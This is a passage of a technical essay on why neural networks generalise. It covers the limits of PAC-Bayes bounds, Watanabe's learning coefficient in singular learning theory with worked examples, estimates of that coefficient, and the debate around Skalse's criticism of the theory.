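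The Gaussian bounds of Dziugaite and Roy don't have this problem, but they cover only the noisy network. In their example with 600 hidden units, the noise raised the test error from 1.8% to 3.4%. Compression bounds similarly cover only the compressed network, but the bounds of Than and Phan apply to unmodified networks.

Tuning the prior can make a bound look better than it should. Dziugaite and Roy chose the variance of their prior after training, which is allowed because they had listed the candidates in advance and given each a share of the failure probability. The penalty was roughly a dozen nats. Similarly, choosing among a billion architectures would add only 21 nats if the list didn't depend on the data. Training the prior's centre on some of the examples is more problematic, because the bound may then leave out most of the learning, as it did for the compressed image networks.

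### A learnable problem with an unlimited KL divergence

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that the theorem can fail even for threshold rules on a line, the class with VC dimension 1. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any rule that fits them to have a true error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however many positions the threshold can take. But for every learning algorithm and every number $N$, there is a distribution of correctly labelled examples for which, with probability at least 1/16, either

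$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)>N\quad\text{or}\quad L_D(Q)>\tfrac14.$$

This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The learned rule has to change its answer somewhere, and the place depends on the training examples. The proof first shows that there is a large set of positions on which the algorithm's behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels. If we move one particular example within this set without changing the order, the place where the answer changes moves with it. No prior can give a high probability to all of the many possible places, so the KL divergence grows with the size of the set.

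The hard distribution in the theorem has to depend on the algorithm. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can choose a short list of thresholds that covers all cases well enough, and use an algorithm that returns only those.

The failure is mild in practice. If the inputs are 64-bit integers, a prior that gives every threshold equal probability adds at most about 44 nats to the bound's complexity term. With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the error of a rule that fits them all is about 5.4%. The theorem requires the number of examples to grow only with the iterated logarithm of the number of positions, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1. The iterated logarithm of $2^{65{,}536}$ is 5. Livni and Moran call this slow growth perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

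Alquier reports that later "conditional" PAC-Bayes bounds solve the problem by letting the prior depend on a larger set of examples, from which the training set is drawn at random. For a training set of 1,000 drawn from 2,000 different points, thresholds can label the larger set in only 2,001 ways, so the penalty for fitting the labels need not exceed 7.6 nats, however many positions the threshold can take.

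## The learning coefficient in singular learning theory

The marginal likelihood of a large network is hard to compute, but singular learning theory describes how fast it falls as the training set grows. The statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed this theory since about 2000, and the result holds for a fixed network and a very large number of examples. The rate depends on how many settings of the weights are almost as good as the best one.

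### The volume of nearly optimal weights

The loss in this theory is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Let $K(w)$ be the excess loss of the weights $w$, meaning their expected loss on new data minus the lowest that the network can reach. Let $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all weights with an excess loss below $\varepsilon$. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains why, for small $\varepsilon$,

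$$\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. When $m=1$, halving the allowed excess loss divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify weights that are good enough.

In a regular model, only one setting of the $d$ weights is optimal, and $K$ is shaped like a bowl around it. The nearly optimal weights fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. Neural networks are singular because many settings of the weights can give the same function. This makes the nearly optimal region larger, so $\lambda$ can be far below $d/2$.

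The free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. With $n$ examples, the data can't rule out weights whose excess loss is below about $1/n$. These weights have a prior probability of roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, which adds $\lambda\ln n$ to the free energy. In full,

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1),$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the training loss of the optimal weights $w_0$. The expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy when we add it. Since $\lambda\ln(n+1)-\lambda\ln n\approx\lambda/n$, the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner, which averages its predictions over the posterior, is

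$$\frac{\lambda}{n}+o\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The theorem requires independent examples, a bounded set of weights, a loss that is an analytic function of the weights, and a prior that is positive at the optimal weights. It also requires a limit on how much the excess loss varies between examples. This last condition always holds in the realisable case, where some setting of the weights gives the true distribution exactly.

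The generalisation gap depends on a different quantity, $\nu$, which measures how much the predictions vary across the posterior. Watanabe shows that the expected training loss is $(\lambda-2\nu)/n$ above the optimal loss. The expected true loss is $\lambda/n$ above it, so the expected gap is about $2\nu/n$.

### A network with two weights

Consider the model $y=a\tanh(bx)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $x$ also has a standard Gaussian distribution and the prior is uniform over $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and $1$. If the true function is zero, the excess loss is

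$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12\,a^2\,\mathbb E[\tanh^2(bx)],$$

which stays within constant factors of $a^2b^2$. The optimal weights form a cross, since the output is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$. The nearly optimal weights are those with $|ab|$ below about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and they occupy a share

$$\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

of the square. So $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$.

Now suppose the true function is $a_0\tanh(b_0x)$, where both weights are nonzero. Changing $a$ affects the function differently from changing $b$, so the excess loss grows quadratically in every direction from $(a_0,b_0)$. The nearly optimal weights fill a small ellipse with area proportional to $\varepsilon$, which gives $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$. The weights $(-a_0,-b_0)$ give the same function, but the second ellipse around them only doubles the total area and leaves the exponent $\lambda$ unchanged.

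With 1,000 examples, the expected excess loss is about 0.0005 if the truth is zero and 0.001 if it isn't. The function class and the inputs are the same in both cases, so any class-level measure would have the same value.

Larger networks behave similarly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) considers a network of four such units, with eight weights in total, when the true function needs only one unit. The needed unit contributes 1 to the coefficient and each spare unit contributes at most 1/2, so $\lambda$ is at most 2.5. If the true function needs all four units, $\lambda$ is 4.

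### Estimating the coefficient around trained weights

We can't calculate $\lambda$ for most real networks, and training finds one setting of the weights rather than a posterior. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restrict the volume to a small ball around a local minimum $w^*$ of the true loss. The exponent is then the local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$. They estimate it by

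$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb E_w[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where the average is over random weights near $w^*$, drawn with a density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{\ln n}L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

To draw them, they start at the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds noise. In a regular model, the noise raises the average loss by $\ln n/(2n)$ in each of the $d$ directions, so the estimate is $d/2$, which is the correct value. Flat directions add less to the estimate. The factor $1/\ln n$ comes from Watanabe's earlier estimator of the free energy, in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012).

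The estimates matched the theoretical values for linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues then trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, even when the training loss was close to zero. The true coefficients of this network are unknown, so only comparisons between the estimates are informative. All the runs used the same labels, so the experiment doesn't show how the coefficient responds to random labels.

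### Compression, grokking and corrupted labels

A low learning coefficient $\lambda$ should make a network easier to compress, because its weights need less precision. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues prove a version of this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They cover the set of possible distributions with a finite grid and give shorter codes to grid points that occupy more volume in weight space. Describing a grid point and then using it to encode $n$ data points takes $\lambda\ln n$ more nats than encoding the data with the true distribution, apart from smaller terms.

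They also estimated the coefficient during the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates generally tolerated less compression before their loss rose by a set amount. When the models were compressed by rounding their weights, the relation was linear over much of training. This is useful evidence that the estimates are meaningful at a scale where nobody knows the true values, though it concerns description length rather than the generalisation gap.

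In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the coefficient to grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising that the modular-addition network showed. They derive formulas for shallow networks with quadratic units and describe grokking as a move from a region with a higher coefficient to one with a lower coefficient. By the free-energy formula, if two regions have equal loss, the posterior odds in favour of the one with the lower coefficient are $n$, the number of examples, raised to the difference in their coefficients. With 3,800 examples and a difference of 10, the odds are about $10^{36}$ to 1. Gradient descent can still stay in the memorising region for a long time, so Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing of the change to the training dynamics, not to the coefficient.

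*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) directly tests the effect of corrupted labels by training networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits with a growing share of the labels flipped. With more flipped labels, the volume of good solutions shrank more sharply just outside the trained weights. With fully random labels, it then grew again at intermediate distances. The sharper shrinkage is what one would expect if memorisation requires precise weights. But these volumes were measured at finite distances, and the learning coefficient is a limit at vanishing excess loss, so they don't show how the coefficient changes.

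### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A low coefficient means that a function takes up a lot of volume in weight space, but the theorems don't imply that such functions are simple or suit real data.

His example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 weights, in which the coefficient of $x^k$ is a product of $k+1$ weights. He claims that the learning coefficient is lowest for complicated solutions such as $x^4$. This seems to be wrong, because by Watanabe's rules each of the five polynomial coefficients contributes 1/2, whether or not it is zero, so $\lambda=5/2$ for every polynomial in the class. The multiplicity even favours the constant function slightly.

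However, a different example supports his point. The model $f(x)=(1+s^3)x^4$ has a single weight $s$. Near $s=0$, where the function is $x^4$, the excess loss grows as $s^6$ and $\lambda=1/6$. Near $s=-1$, where the function is zero, the excess loss grows quadratically and $\lambda=1/2$. The theory therefore favours $x^4$ over zero in this model.

In the discussion of Skalse's essay, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the coefficient does depend on the architecture, through the map from weights to functions, as well as on the prior and the true distribution. He is right, as the tanh example shows. But Skalse's complaint is that the general theorems hold for any such map, good or bad. We can use them to work out what follows from a low coefficient, but not when to expect one.

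Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, largely agreed. He separated the question of how an overparameterised model *can* generalise from why neural networks *do* generalise on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first question, and said that it is far from answering the second. He still thinks it makes progress on the second, by reducing it to why the learning coefficient is low for networks on natural data.

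Another participant suggested that if a small network generated the data, a larger one has spare units and therefore a low coefficient, as in the example with four tanh units. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small network. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the data that doesn't follow from singular learning theory.

They also disagreed about how much it matters that networks are trained by gradient descent. Skalse accepts the Bayesian posterior as a good approximation to the results of gradient descent, and the comparison of a million training runs with posterior samples is some evidence for this. Murfet thinks the two differ more. Grokking supports Murfet's view, at least for the early part of training.

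### How much data the limit needs

Skalse's other main objection is that generalisation isn't mysterious with unlimited data, since a finite VC dimension already guarantees it. Singular learning theory gives a sharper rate, but that rate may apply only to enormous training sets, even for a model with two weights. If the true function in the tanh model has $a_0=b_0=0.1$, it is almost exactly the line $0.01x$. It takes about 20,000 examples to distinguish this function from zero, and about 300 million to distinguish it from a straight line. Until then, the data determine only the product $ab$, and the model behaves as if its coefficient were about 1/2, although the correct limit is 1.

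*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes a similar argument for 128 tanh units that learn the zero function. In its experiment, the estimated coefficient kept rising with the sample size $n$, roughly as $(\ln n)^2$. The essay puts the limit at 64, which is too high, and concludes that no realistic dataset could reach it. If all the inner weights are below $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, every unit is linear up to an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and only one sum of products has to be small. This region alone gives an upper bound of 21.7 on $\lambda$, and keeping more terms of the series for tanh lowers the bound to about 5.7. The theory may therefore apply at much smaller sample sizes than the essay claims, though the estimate still depends on the sample size over a wide range.

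A related essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, points out that the theory holds the number of weights fixed while $n$ grows and needs a clear separation between quantities that are exactly zero and those that aren't. The strengths of the independent directions in real weight matrices often fall off gradually, with no such separation. The essay still treats the estimates as useful measurements of volume at a finite scale, which seems the safest way to read the results for Pythia and the residual network.

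### Random labels in the large-sample theory

The true distribution of random labels is simple, although the labels themselves are complicated to memorise. Each of the ten classes has probability 1/10, whatever the image, and a network can represent this exactly by setting its last layer of weights to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer of 512 units, that layer has 5,120 weights, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is at most 2,560, compared with about 605,000 for a regular model of the same size. $\lambda$ could even be lower for random labels than for true ones.

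In the limit of infinite data, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner gives every class a probability of about 1/10. Its training loss and true loss both approach $\ln10\approx2.3$ nats, and it memorises nothing. This prediction is reasonable when examples far outnumber weights, and small language models no longer memorised all of their random text once there was too much of it.

The image networks, by contrast, had a training loss close to zero on random labels. The formula for the training loss gives zero only if $2\nu-\lambda$ equals $n\ln10$, which is about 115,000 for CIFAR-10. That value grows in proportion to $n$, but $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are constants in the theory, so the expansion doesn't describe the random-label test.

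The free energy still distinguishes the two datasets. With random labels, its first term is $n\ln10$ whatever the value of $\lambda$, and this is the same term that made the PAC-Bayes bound vacuous. With true labels, the first term could be close to zero. If it were, and if the expansion held at this sample size, the 5,250 nats needed for a 10% error bound would correspond to a coefficient of about 485.

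Estimating the local coefficient at the memorising weights doesn't solve the problem either. Those weights minimise the training loss, but their true loss is high because the network is confidently wrong about most new images. The definition of the local coefficient requires weights near a minimum of the true loss, and these aren't. The estimator still returns a number there, and it may well be larger than for true labels, but the theorem relating $\lambda/n$ to the error on new data doesn't apply to it.
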